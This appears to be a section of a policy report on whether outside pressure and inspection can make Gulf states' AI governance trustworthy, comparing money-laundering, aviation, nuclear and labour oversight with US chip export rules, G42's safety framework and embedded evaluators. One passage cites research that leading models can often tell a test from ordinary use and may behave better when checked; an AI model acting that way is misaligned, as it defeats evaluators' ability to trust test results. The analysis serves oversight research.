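The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body in Paris, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. No treaty obliges the UAE to police its banks to foreigners' satisfaction, but FATF puts pressure on it to do so. Assessors from other countries examine each state and publish the results. A country with serious weaknesses goes on a list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", known as the grey list, and commits to fixing the weaknesses by agreed dates (FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2022)).

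FATF can't fine anyone, but banks around the world check payments from a listed country more closely. A 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper estimated that listing cuts capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. The UAE may have lost less, since foreign money poured into Dubai property while the country was on the list.

The UAE received a "highly critical" evaluation in 2020 and was added to FATF's greylist on 4 March 2022, according to Vixio's *FATF Takes UAE Off Greylist* (2024). By then FATF acknowledged considerable progress. According to The Asian Banker, it still wanted investigations and prosecutions to match the amount of dirty money likely to pass through such a large financial centre. The UAE's laws had therefore improved faster than its enforcement, much as with data protection.

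This time enforcement followed. Investment International lists a new executive office to combat money laundering, a special court for financial crime and new guidelines for banks and other businesses. The office and Dubai's money-laundering court both date from 2021, so the threat of being listed was already having an effect before the UAE was listed. The UAE completed all fifteen items on its action plan, according to the state news agency (Arab News' *UAE removed from Financial Action Task Force watchlist* (2024)), and FATF took it off the list on 23 February 2024, less than two years after adding it. Pakistan had taken four years to get off the list.

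This case supports the argument for rule by decree, since the cabinet finished fifteen reforms in less than two years. But the same cabinet, with the same powers, let a six-month deadline for data rules slip by years. For the fifteen reforms, FATF set the deadlines, foreign assessors checked the work, and banks and investors had a reason to care about the result.

Some outsiders remained unconvinced. Two months after the delisting, the European Parliament voted against taking the UAE off the EU's own list of high-risk countries, and the EU did not remove it until 2025. In May 2024 dozens of news organisations published *Dubai Unlocked*, an investigation of leaked property records that found alleged criminals and people under sanctions among the owners of Dubai homes. The records dated mainly from 2020 and 2022, so they are little evidence of whether the reforms worked, but they show that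 outsiders needed a leak to learn who owned the homes.

The UAE now publishes more about its own performance. It confiscated 4.26 billion dirhams (about $1.2 billion) in 2025 and received about 80,000 reports of suspicious transactions, according to Al Bayan's *الإمارات تعزز منظومة النزاهة المالية بمجهودات استثنائية خلال 2025* (2026). These figures don't show whether officials went after anyone powerful. At a meeting in June, the foreign minister, another of the president's brothers, reviewed progress on FATF's next evaluation, according to Emirates 24|7's *Abdullah bin Zayed chairs meeting on anti-money laundering, countering financing of terrorism* (2026).

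Saudi Arabia's case shows that politics can weaken this kind of pressure. In February 2019 the European Commission put the kingdom on a draft of its own money-laundering list. The EU's member governments unanimously rejected the list a few weeks later, after Saudi and American lobbying. Saudi Arabia became a full member of FATF that June.

### A crash report that criticised the ruler's airline

Aviation has the most routine outside checks. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sends auditors to ask each government hundreds of standard questions about pilot licensing, aircraft inspection and accident investigation, and it publishes a percentage score. Emirati officials have reported scores above 98%, compared with a world average in the sixties. The US Federal Aviation Administration also rates foreign regulators, and it gives both monarchies a passing grade. Airlines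 from a country that fails can't add routes to the United States.

A high score could just mean good paperwork, so an accident is more informative. On 3 August 2016, an Emirates Boeing 777 crashed at Dubai airport after its pilots tried to abort a landing. All 300 people on board escaped, but a firefighter died. Dubai's government owns Emirates, and the airline's chairman, an uncle of the ruler, also headed Dubai's own aviation authority.

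Federal investigators published their final report in February 2020. They criticised both the crew and the airline's training, which had not prepared pilots to abort a landing so close to the runway. International rules require the country where a crash happens to investigate it and publish a report, and entitle the country that made the aircraft to take part. American investigators and Boeing therefore had their own knowledge of what happened, which would have made a whitewash hard to hide.

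If an Emirati body can publish a report criticising the airline Emirates, it could in principle publish one criticising the AI company G42. But no international rule yet sets out who investigates an AI accident, who may take part or what the investigators must publish.

### Deaths without a cause

Deaths of migrant workers are a useful contrast because foreigners care about them but have little right to inspect anything. Both countries have labour inspectors and ban outdoor work in the midday heat in summer, but neither publishes figures that let an outsider work out how many foreign workers die, where and of what.

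In 2022 the Vital Signs Partnership, a group of human rights organisations, estimated that as many as 10,000 workers from South and Southeast Asia die in the Gulf states each year. More than half of the deaths were effectively unexplained, because the certificates gave causes like "natural causes" or "cardiac arrest". Some of these people certainly died of ordinary illnesses, but without autopsies nobody can tell them apart from young men killed by heat.

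Human Rights Watch reported in May 2025 on workers who had died in Saudi Arabia from falls, electrocution and, in one case, decapitation. It found that officials wrongly classified many deaths as natural and then did not investigate them or pay compensation. The kingdom's occupational safety council has put work-related deaths at 1.12 per 100,000 workers, about a third of the American rate. The council may have correctly counted the deaths that employers reported to it, but outsiders can't check, and the count would leave out any death recorded as natural.

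The UAE has had similar gaps. *Construction Week*, a trade magazine, asked embassies and counted 880 deaths of foreign construction workers in the country in 2004. Dubai's register of workplace deaths listed 34 construction workers that year. The magazine's figure covered more causes of death and more emirates, but that can hardly explain the whole difference. In October 2021 the organisers of the Expo 2020 world fair in Dubai said that five workers had died building the site, then corrected the number to three. They had released no overall total until the fair opened and international journalists arrived.

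Monarchies can accept outside scrutiny, as neighbouring Qatar did under pressure over the 2022 football World Cup. It let the International Labour Organization open an office in Doha. In 2021 that office reported 50 work-related deaths in 2020 and explained where the data were incomplete.

### Hertog's efficient islands

Steffen Hertog, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, has a good partial explanation for why the same state would run an excellent nuclear regulator and fail to find out why its construction workers die. His book *Princes, Brokers, and Bureaucrats* (2010) describes how the Saudi state grew after oil money arrived. The royal family handed out ministries and jobs to reward relatives and allies, so much of the bureaucracy became bloated and slow. But when the leadership badly needed something to work, it built a separate organisation and protected it from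 the rest of the bureaucracy. Hertog's examples include the central bank and SABIC, the state petrochemicals company.

Such an organisation works well because it can pay more than a ministry and hire on merit, including foreigners. Its head also deals directly with the ruler, who judges it by results, so other officials can't fill it with their relatives or block its permits. Hertog extended the argument in *Defying the Resource Curse*, also from 2010, to explain why several Gulf states own profitable companies when most oil states own badly run ones. He argues that Gulf rulers had no history of populist politics and were free to set economic policy, so they could tell managers to make money and leave them alone.

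FANR fits this pattern closely. A decree created it from scratch, its first two directors general came from the United States and Sweden, and it answers to a ministry at the centre of power. G42 and Humain also fit the pattern. An AI regulator built the same way could become competent within a few years.

These agencies depend on the ruler to protect their independence. An agency's head can appeal to the palace if a minister applies pressure, but has no one to appeal to if the palace does. Aramco, probably the best-run organisation in Saudi Arabia, stayed competent through a change of leadership in September 2019. Within about a week, Khalid al-Falih lost its chairmanship to the head of the Public Investment Fund, and then his job as energy minister to one of the king's sons.

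Outsiders can therefore trust an insulated agency on questions where the ruler wants an honest answer. He wants one about reactors, and probably about banks when the country risks being grey-listed. He has less need for one about the deaths of labourers, whose families live in Nepal or Bangladesh. With a frontier model, he might want the agency to tell him the truth privately but reassure the public.

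### What AI has and hasn't got

In the better cases, outsiders helped provide a treaty or penalty that made failure damaging, inspectors who could get in, and a standard that everyone had agreed on beforehand.

| Field | Treaty or sanction | Inspectors with access | Agreed standard | Can outsiders believe the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, UAE | Both | Yes, across the country | Yes | Largely |
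| Nuclear activities, Saudi Arabia | Treaty | At declared sites only | Yes, but not its fullest version | For declared sites |
| Money laundering, UAE | Grey list | Visiting assessors | Yes | Partly |
| Aviation, both | Both | Visiting auditors | Yes | Largely |
| Migrant deaths, both | Weak | Hardly any | Yes, but little applied | No |
| Frontier AI, both | No treaty; the US can withhold chips | No general right of entry | No | Not yet |

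A handful of cases can't prove that these features caused the trust. Rulers may accept inspectors mostly where they expect to pass inspection, and the UAE wanted a safe reactor anyway. The grey list case is stronger evidence because the UAE's behaviour changed in the same field, under the same government, once outsiders threatened a penalty.

The only real sanction for AI is American control over exports of advanced chips, along with the inspection terms the United States attaches to them. No treaty gives foreign inspectors the right to enter an AI data centre, and no international body does for AI what the IAEA does for nuclear technology.

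An agreed standard for judging AI models may be the hardest part to supply. FANR, the UAE's nuclear regulator, became good quickly because it could copy. By law, it must take account of international standards when it writes rules. Its reviewers in 2011 judged it against rules that already existed, and it hired people who had spent their careers regulating reactors elsewhere. An Emirati or Saudi AI regulator could borrow the EU's duties for model developers, but no agreed threshold or test separates a safe model from a dangerous one.

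Nuclear inspectors also have a physical advantage, because uranium doesn't copy itself. At a plant that processes it, they can draw up a balance:

$$\text{missing} = \text{opening stock} + \text{receipts} - \text{shipments} - \text{closing stock}$$

Suppose a plant starts the year with 1,000 kg of nuclear material, receives 300 kg and ships 280 kg. It should hold 1,020 kg. If inspectors measure 995 kg, then 25 kg is unaccounted for. That would be alarming if it were uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, because the IAEA treats 25 kg as roughly enough for a bomb. Inspectors have to allow for measurement error, but they know what material they are looking for and how much of it matters.

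The same sum can't detect a stolen model, because a thief who copies the weights leaves the originals in place and the closing stock is still correct. Inspectors would need network records and security checks instead, and the host controls most of those.

Testing what a model can do is harder still. If testers get it to break into a power grid's control system, they know it can, but if they fail, the model may be incapable or they may not have asked cleverly enough. Joe Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could often tell a test from ordinary use, so a model, unlike a reactor, might behave better when someone is checking.

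Some of what an AI inspector would want to know is still easy to check, including chips' serial numbers, whether server rooms are locked, and electricity use, which stays high for weeks during a large training run. A government that wanted to earn trust the way the UAE did at Barakah could start by letting outsiders check these things and publishing what they found.

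## Can foreign governments, companies and inspectors supply the missing checks?

Foreigners already check some of what happens in Gulf data centres, because the most important equipment inside is American. US export licences, a contract between Microsoft and G42, the AI companies' own safety rules and outside evaluators all give outsiders some information or power. US officials mostly wanted the licences to keep chips and models away from China. But protecting a model from theft does not make it safe, because a data centre can keep out Chinese spies and still be used to train a model that can attack power grids.

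### What an export licence can ask for

Since 2023, companies have needed an export licence from the US Commerce Department to send the most advanced AI chips to the UAE or Saudi Arabia. The department can refuse a licence or attach conditions to it. In principle, these conditions could cover who enters the data centre, who rents the chips, or which tests a model must pass before anyone uses it.

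In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced an AI partnership along with the Abu Dhabi campus. The UAE promised to align its national security rules with America's and to keep unauthorized users from getting American technology. According to press reports, the plan covered up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies.

The chips came slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each for G42 and Humain, subject to "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). That week Saudi Arabia also signed its own AI partnership with the United States, under which the kingdom would get American AI systems and those systems would be protected from foreign influence.

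These first approvals were already large enough to matter. The EU's threshold for the most powerful models, for example, is 10²⁵ training operations. A Blackwell chip of the newest type can do roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and large training runs typically use about 40% of that. The time needed to reach the threshold is therefore

$$\frac{10^{25}}{35{,}000 \times 2.5 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4} \approx 286{,}000 \text{ seconds}$$

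or a little over three days. The best models now take far more computing than this. Still, one licence covered enough chips to train a model that would fall under Europe's strictest rules.

American law keeps individual licences confidential, so outsiders can't read the conditions, but officials have said they are meant to prevent diversion, which means shipping the chips on to China or another banned destination. Officials also worry that a Chinese company could rent the chips over the internet, and that a thief could copy the weights of an American model. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reports that, after a meeting in March 2026, the State Department promised the UAE continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance". The department also praised G42's progress on a "Regulated Technology Environment", the company's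 system for keeping controlled chips secure.

The United States once came close to controlling exports of models as well as chips. In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to send abroad the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, two days before companies had to comply. Even this rule was mainly about theft, so an owner who guarded the weights well might have got a licence for a very dangerous model.

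### The July exemption

On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department stopped requiring licences for many shipments to the UAE. The new rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lets Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, receive advanced chips without a licence. The exemption also covers G42, its cloud company Core42, and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. MGX still needs licences, but the department says it intends to review applications involving the fund favourably.

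Just Security concluded that state-backed companies like G42 could now buy millions of chips without the earlier security conditions. It added that the limits on Chinese customers' remote access were part of the licences and ended with them. This is right about G42 but too broad for the country as a whole. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026), describes the rule as widening access to exceptions, a smaller change than the press coverage suggested. Other Emirati companies still need licences for these chips, as does anyone sending them on to China. Restrictions on dangerous uses and users also remain.

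The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become an American company, mostly owned by American investors. If G42 hasn't made that change by then, it will have to apply for approval.

Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, rejected some of the criticism as inaccurate and said the upgrade would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). He has an obvious interest in saying so, but he may be right, because a country with privileged status could lose it if chips go missing.

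The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) justifies the change by citing the UAE's defence partnership with the United States and its support in the war with Iran, reasons that have little to do with AI. The bureau keeps an export control officer in the UAE and works with local authorities to catch smugglers. An officer can check that a chip is still in its rack, but would learn little from that about the model running on it. The rule does not require model testing, and the bureau can no longer demand a test from G42 before each shipment.

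Saudi Arabia did not get the upgrade. Humain still needs licences, so the US government now has more formal control over new chips for Saudi Arabia than over new chips for G42. The difference may not last, because the Saudis will probably ask for similar terms, according to Just Security.

### The San Francisco Declaration

In November 2026 the UAE, the United States and eight other countries signed a declaration on AI security. The signatories all belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates the supply of chips, minerals and other things AI needs. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) does not list Saudi Arabia among the signatories.

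The declaration aims to prevent the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. It sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), called the signatories "an exclusive small circle" that was politicising the supply chain.

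The working groups might eventually agree on security standards for data centres, which would be useful. But no reported provision of the declaration gives inspectors a right to enter a site or calls for model testing. For now, the declaration adds a diplomatic promise to the Emirati government's existing promises about theft.

### Microsoft's contract with G42

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The Biden administration supported the partnership, according to CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft*. American officials wanted G42 to get rid of its Chinese investments and equipment.

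The companies also signed what they called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which they worked out in consultation with both governments. They described it as a binding commitment to the "secure, trusted, and responsible development and deployment of AI". The full text does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell what "responsible" obliges G42 to do.

Smith explained some of the terms to Reuters in May 2024. G42 has to know who its customers are, and Microsoft can impose financial penalties if G42 breaks the agreement. It can enforce the penalties through arbitration in London rather than the Emirati courts, and could try to seize G42's assets in other countries.

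Contracts enforced abroad are a good answer to part of the commitment problem. The ruler of Abu Dhabi can't change a contract that arbitrators in London will interpret, even though he can change the emirate's laws. A penalty that a foreign creditor can collect in New York or Frankfurt is also more believable than one that depends on a judge in Abu Dhabi.

But only Microsoft can bring the case, and Microsoft is G42's shareholder, supplier and business partner. It would have a strong reason to act if somebody stole its models, but if G42 quietly skipped a safety test on one of its own models, Microsoft might prefer to raise the matter privately with G42's chairman. Smith's seat on the board gives somebody outside the Emirati chain of command a chance to hear about such a problem, though directors normally have to keep company secrets.

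The agreement already protects AI models as well as chips. In November 2025 Microsoft said that its chips in the UAE were running models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Some of the most capable American models of the time were therefore in the country before the first building of the Abu Dhabi campus was complete. Smith had told Reuters that Microsoft was considering a "vault within a vault", a separate part of the data centre with tighter physical access, to protect model weights.

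### G42's rules for its own models

G42 (2025) published a Frontier AI Safety Framework in February 2025, following commitments at the AI summit in Seoul the year before. Unlike the export rules, the framework deals with what a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes its main provisions alongside those of eleven other companies.

Under the framework, G42 monitors whether a model can help with cyberattacks or with biological weapons, for example by enabling someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon. G42 lists autonomous operation and advanced manipulation only as abilities it might add later.

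A G42 model goes through these steps:

1. The company runs preliminary tests, using public benchmarks and its own. If the model does worse on the relevant public benchmarks than another company's model that is known to be below the danger threshold, G42 presumes its own model is below it too.
2. If the preliminary tests can't rule out a dangerous ability, G42 studies the model in more depth. Testers try to get around its refusals and may test it in languages such as Arabic or Hindi.
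3. If the model crosses a threshold, G42 has to apply stronger protection against misuse and theft.
4. If G42 can't provide the necessary protection against misuse, it must restrict the model's release. If it can't protect the model against theft, it must pause further development of the model's abilities.

The presumption in the first step is sensible for a company behind the frontier, because testing every small model in depth would waste money, but it depends on the other company's tests being good. The pause rule is firmer than anything in Emirati law.

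A governance board of four G42 officers oversees the framework: the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. The board investigates possible breaches and reports serious ones to the company's executive leadership committee, which also approves changes to the framework. If the board wanted to pause a model and the executives disagreed, the published provisions would give it no one outside G42 to appeal to. G42's chairman also chairs the AI council, and its chief executive is a member.

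G42 promised an annual external review of the framework and annual transparency reports. Reviewers could judge the framework's rules adequate without checking whether G42 follows them. Anthropic's policy at the time, by comparison, promised a roughly annual external review of whether the company had followed its main procedures.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, rated twelve companies' published commitments against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. G42 came third:

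| Company | Overall score | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 20% |

G42 did especially well for its governance board, the only management committee dedicated to these risks at any of the twelve companies. It did badly on outside verification because it asks for external advice only "as deemed appropriate". None of the twelve promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

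G42 scored higher than Google DeepMind, which is mildly surprising for a company from an absolute monarchy, but there are two reasons to be careful with this result. The researchers worked at SaferAI and disclose that it helped G42 write its framework. They also rated only the companies' documents, and a company can write a good document and ignore it.

The framework covers G42's own models, but the company matters more to frontier AI as a landlord, and the framework doesn't require tenants on the Abu Dhabi campus to test anything. The country's other developers are even less committed. The Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models, signed the Seoul commitments but had not published a framework by the time of SaferAI's assessment. Neither had five other companies, including France's Mistral.

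Humain does not appear to have published anything equivalent. It didn't exist when companies signed the Seoul commitments, and it was not among the twelve companies METR counted in December 2025. Outsiders therefore have no published company rule for when Humain would stop training a dangerous model, and SDAIA's framework would leave that decision to Humain.

### Do American safety rules travel?

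An American laboratory's safety policy applies to its models wherever the chips are. If OpenAI trained a model in Abu Dhabi, its staff would still have to test it under OpenAI's rules before release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control, along with security, reporting and advice from outside experts.

Some American and European laws can also apply to AI work in the Gulf. California requires large frontier developers to publish such a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. These requirements would still apply to OpenAI if it rented a data center in the Gulf. The EU's AI Act covers any developer that offers a model on the European market, wherever the model was trained. The European Commission could therefore demand documents about a model trained in Abu Dhabi if the developer wanted to sell it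 in the EU.

European law could reach an Emirati developer. The EU's AI Act relaxes some duties for open models, but not for those it classes as most powerful. If a future K2 model passed the Act's computing threshold, the Commission could require safety tests and fine the institute that developed it. The institute has an office in Paris, so it would find the Commission harder to ignore. The Act would not help with a model that a Gulf security service kept for its own use.

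The policies vary a lot in quality, and the weakest one matters most for Saudi Arabia because it belongs to xAI, which plans a 500 MW site there. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 0% for its published measures against model theft, compared with 40% for OpenAI, because xAI said only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". xAI may have better security than it described, or may have improved it since, but its published policy gives outsiders little reason to believe that its models would be secure in the kingdom.

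Even a good policy binds only the laboratory's own staff. The landlord's guards and technicians work under the landlord's rules.

### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

Anthropic was one of two American laboratories that gave outsiders unusually good access in autumn 2026. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff from the nonprofit METR had access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large American banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but can't veto the reports.

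OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication delays.

Evaluators working inside an AI company can check safety directly. They can read internal messages, question engineers and learn about tests that went badly. A customs inspector would not have this access. But the arrangement is voluntary, like the IAEA's safety reviews, so a company can stop inviting the evaluators.

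No evaluator is publicly known to have comparable rights at G42, Humain, the Technology Innovation Institute or the institute that makes K2. G42 says METR and SaferAI collaborated on its framework, but that doesn't entitle either group to observe how the company applies it.

K2 is a partial exception because the institute publishes its weights, so an evaluator in London can download the model and test it without permission from Abu Dhabi. Outsiders can check an open model's abilities better than those of a closed American one. But they get access only once the model is released, so they can't stop the release.

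Evaluators in California could probably learn a good deal about an American model on the Abu Dhabi campus, since staff at OpenAI's headquarters can inspect training logs and test results over a network. Checking the building would require a visit, and it is unclear from the terms published so far whether any assessor may inspect the Gulf sites. An assessor who inspected the Abu Dhabi campus would also be subject to the Emirati cybercrime law on confidential data.

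### How far an American order reaches

The US government has shown it can take a frontier model off the market. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide. They came back on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the episode.

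Export controls can have this effect because they cover more than the shipment of goods out of the United States. American law can also restrict software and technical knowledge, and it still applies to controlled American products after they leave the country, as well as to some foreign products made with American technology. Most importantly, the government can give orders to an American company wherever its servers are.

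In the invented case of Northlight, whose model could break into power grids, the US government could therefore have stopped the launch even if everyone in Abu Dhabi wanted it to go ahead. Washington's reach is much shorter when the developer is local:

| Model | Could Washington have it withdrawn? | Could Washington hold up the next version? | Could anyone recall the copies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A closed OpenAI model trained in Abu Dhabi | Yes, by ordering OpenAI | Yes | Mostly, if nobody has stolen it |
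| A closed model built by Humain | Only by putting pressure on Humain | Yes, by refusing it chips | Humain could |
| A K2 model with published weights | No | Partly, by refusing chips | No |

American export rules generally don't apply to software that its maker has published for anyone to download. The US government could still refuse new chips to the K2 developers or restrict what their colleagues in Silicon Valley may do, but neither step would remove the copies of K2 that people abroad have already downloaded.

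Withholding chips also takes time to have an effect. AGSI notes that the UAE released an earlier model, K2 Think, in September 2025, while Gulf companies were still waiting for American licences. Its developers built it on an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so neither a shortage of the newest chips nor a ban on American models would have stopped them.

Chips that have already arrived are even harder to control. The United States can stop sending spare parts and software updates, and it can ask American operators to leave, but it has no publicly known way to switch off a G42 data centre remotely.

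### Who checks Washington?

The American government also has its own interests in the Gulf. It wants to sell chips, attract Emirati money and keep an ally in the war with Iran. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department reportedly approved the November 2025 exports only after pressing the UAE to honour its investment pledges. The July rule mentions more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. American officials who have to weigh a security problem against that investment are in a position much like that of Abu Dhabi's AI council.

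President Trump's family has financial ties to Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs G42 and MGX. Just Security reports that Tahnoon bought a half-billion-dollar stake in World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff, and that the chip approvals came afterwards. MGX also used a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial to invest $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). When the Commerce Department announced the July rule, Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify about it.

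No public evidence shows that the money influenced the chip decisions. World Liberty has said that neither Trump nor Witkoff was involved in selling the stake, and Trump has said he did not know about the sale. The White House denies any conflict of interest and says Trump's children manage his assets through a trust. Still, outsiders asked to trust Washington's judgment of G42 have reason to want an independent assessment as well.

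The American testing system is hard to check as well. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not create a licensing system, but Lawfare points out that the government has held models back in practice, since it also asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

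If testers in this system found a dangerous ability in a model running in Abu Dhabi, the public might never learn of it. Foreign governments would have to take the White House's word that it had acted on the finding.

The way the Commerce Department made the July rule also arguably resembles rule by decree. The rule took effect the day it was announced, without a vote in Congress or a chance for the public to comment. The law on export controls allows this and keeps most such decisions out of the courts. The next president could reverse the rule just as quickly. In less than three years, American policy on chips for the UAE has gone from strict licensing to a planned worldwide system of limits, back to individual approvals, and then to a broad exemption.

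Americans can at least argue about this in public. Reporters revealed the cryptocurrency deals without being jailed, and a senator accused the government of endangering national security. Just Security expected the scrutiny to intensify if Congress changed hands in the November elections. The Democrats won both houses, so from January 2027 their committees can demand documents and question officials under oath. They may find out what conditions the chip licences contained, which the Emirati and Saudi publics have no way to do.

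### Is a chip supplier better than a judge?

Defenders of the monarchies have a strong argument that this leverage matters more than a domestic court. A judge in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh depends on the ruler, who can dismiss him. The ruler has no such power over Nvidia or the Commerce Department, and if he wants frontier AI he needs American chips, because Chinese suppliers can't yet offer enough chips of the same quality.

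There is good evidence that the pressure works. In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware to reassure its American partners. "We cannot work with both sides," he said. G42 then sold its Chinese investments. No Emirati court is known to have made G42 give up anything of similar value.

The sale satisfied the American demand, but G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, may have kept much of his influence over the company's former Chinese investments. Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm that he chairs, reportedly took over the fund that had held them.

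A cut-off would hurt a host country gradually. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 400,000 chips and plans to add 200,000 a year, with each year's chips 40% better than the last. After three years it would have the equivalent of about 1.6 million of today's chips:

$$400{,}000 + 200{,}000 \times (1.4 + 1.4^2 + 1.4^3) \approx 1{,}620{,}000$$

If the United States stopped the shipments now, the recipient country would still have 400,000 chips, about a quarter of what it would have if they continued. A ruler who thinks ahead would want to avoid this. But the chips already delivered would keep working after the cut-off, so a dangerous training run that needed another six weeks could finish.

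The dependence is also mutual. American laboratories want money from MGX, which already owns parts of several of them, and OpenAI plans to use the Abu Dhabi campus. If Washington cut off the chips over one skipped test, it would hurt an American company, an American investor's partner and a wartime ally. Emirati officials know this, so they may doubt that Washington would do it for anything less than a serious leak to China.

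American pressure makes the monarchies careful about what Washington asks for and then checks. So far, Washington has asked for Chinese equipment to be removed, chips to stay where they are and model weights to be secure. A domestic court could in theory hear from a worried engineer or apply a general duty not to endanger people. The Commerce Department has no such duty to people in the Gulf, and it has not publicly asked G42 or Humain to test a model for dangerous abilities.

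The department could attach a testing requirement to Humain's next licence. It could do the same with G42, which will need a new approval after 6 April 2027 unless it has become an American company or the department extends the exemption. There is a precedent for such a condition, because the UAE accepted foreign nuclear inspectors as part of getting reactors its rulers badly wanted. Under the July rule, the department will judge new applicants by American security and foreign policy interests, including their record of compliance, but the rule doesn't mention the safety of their models.
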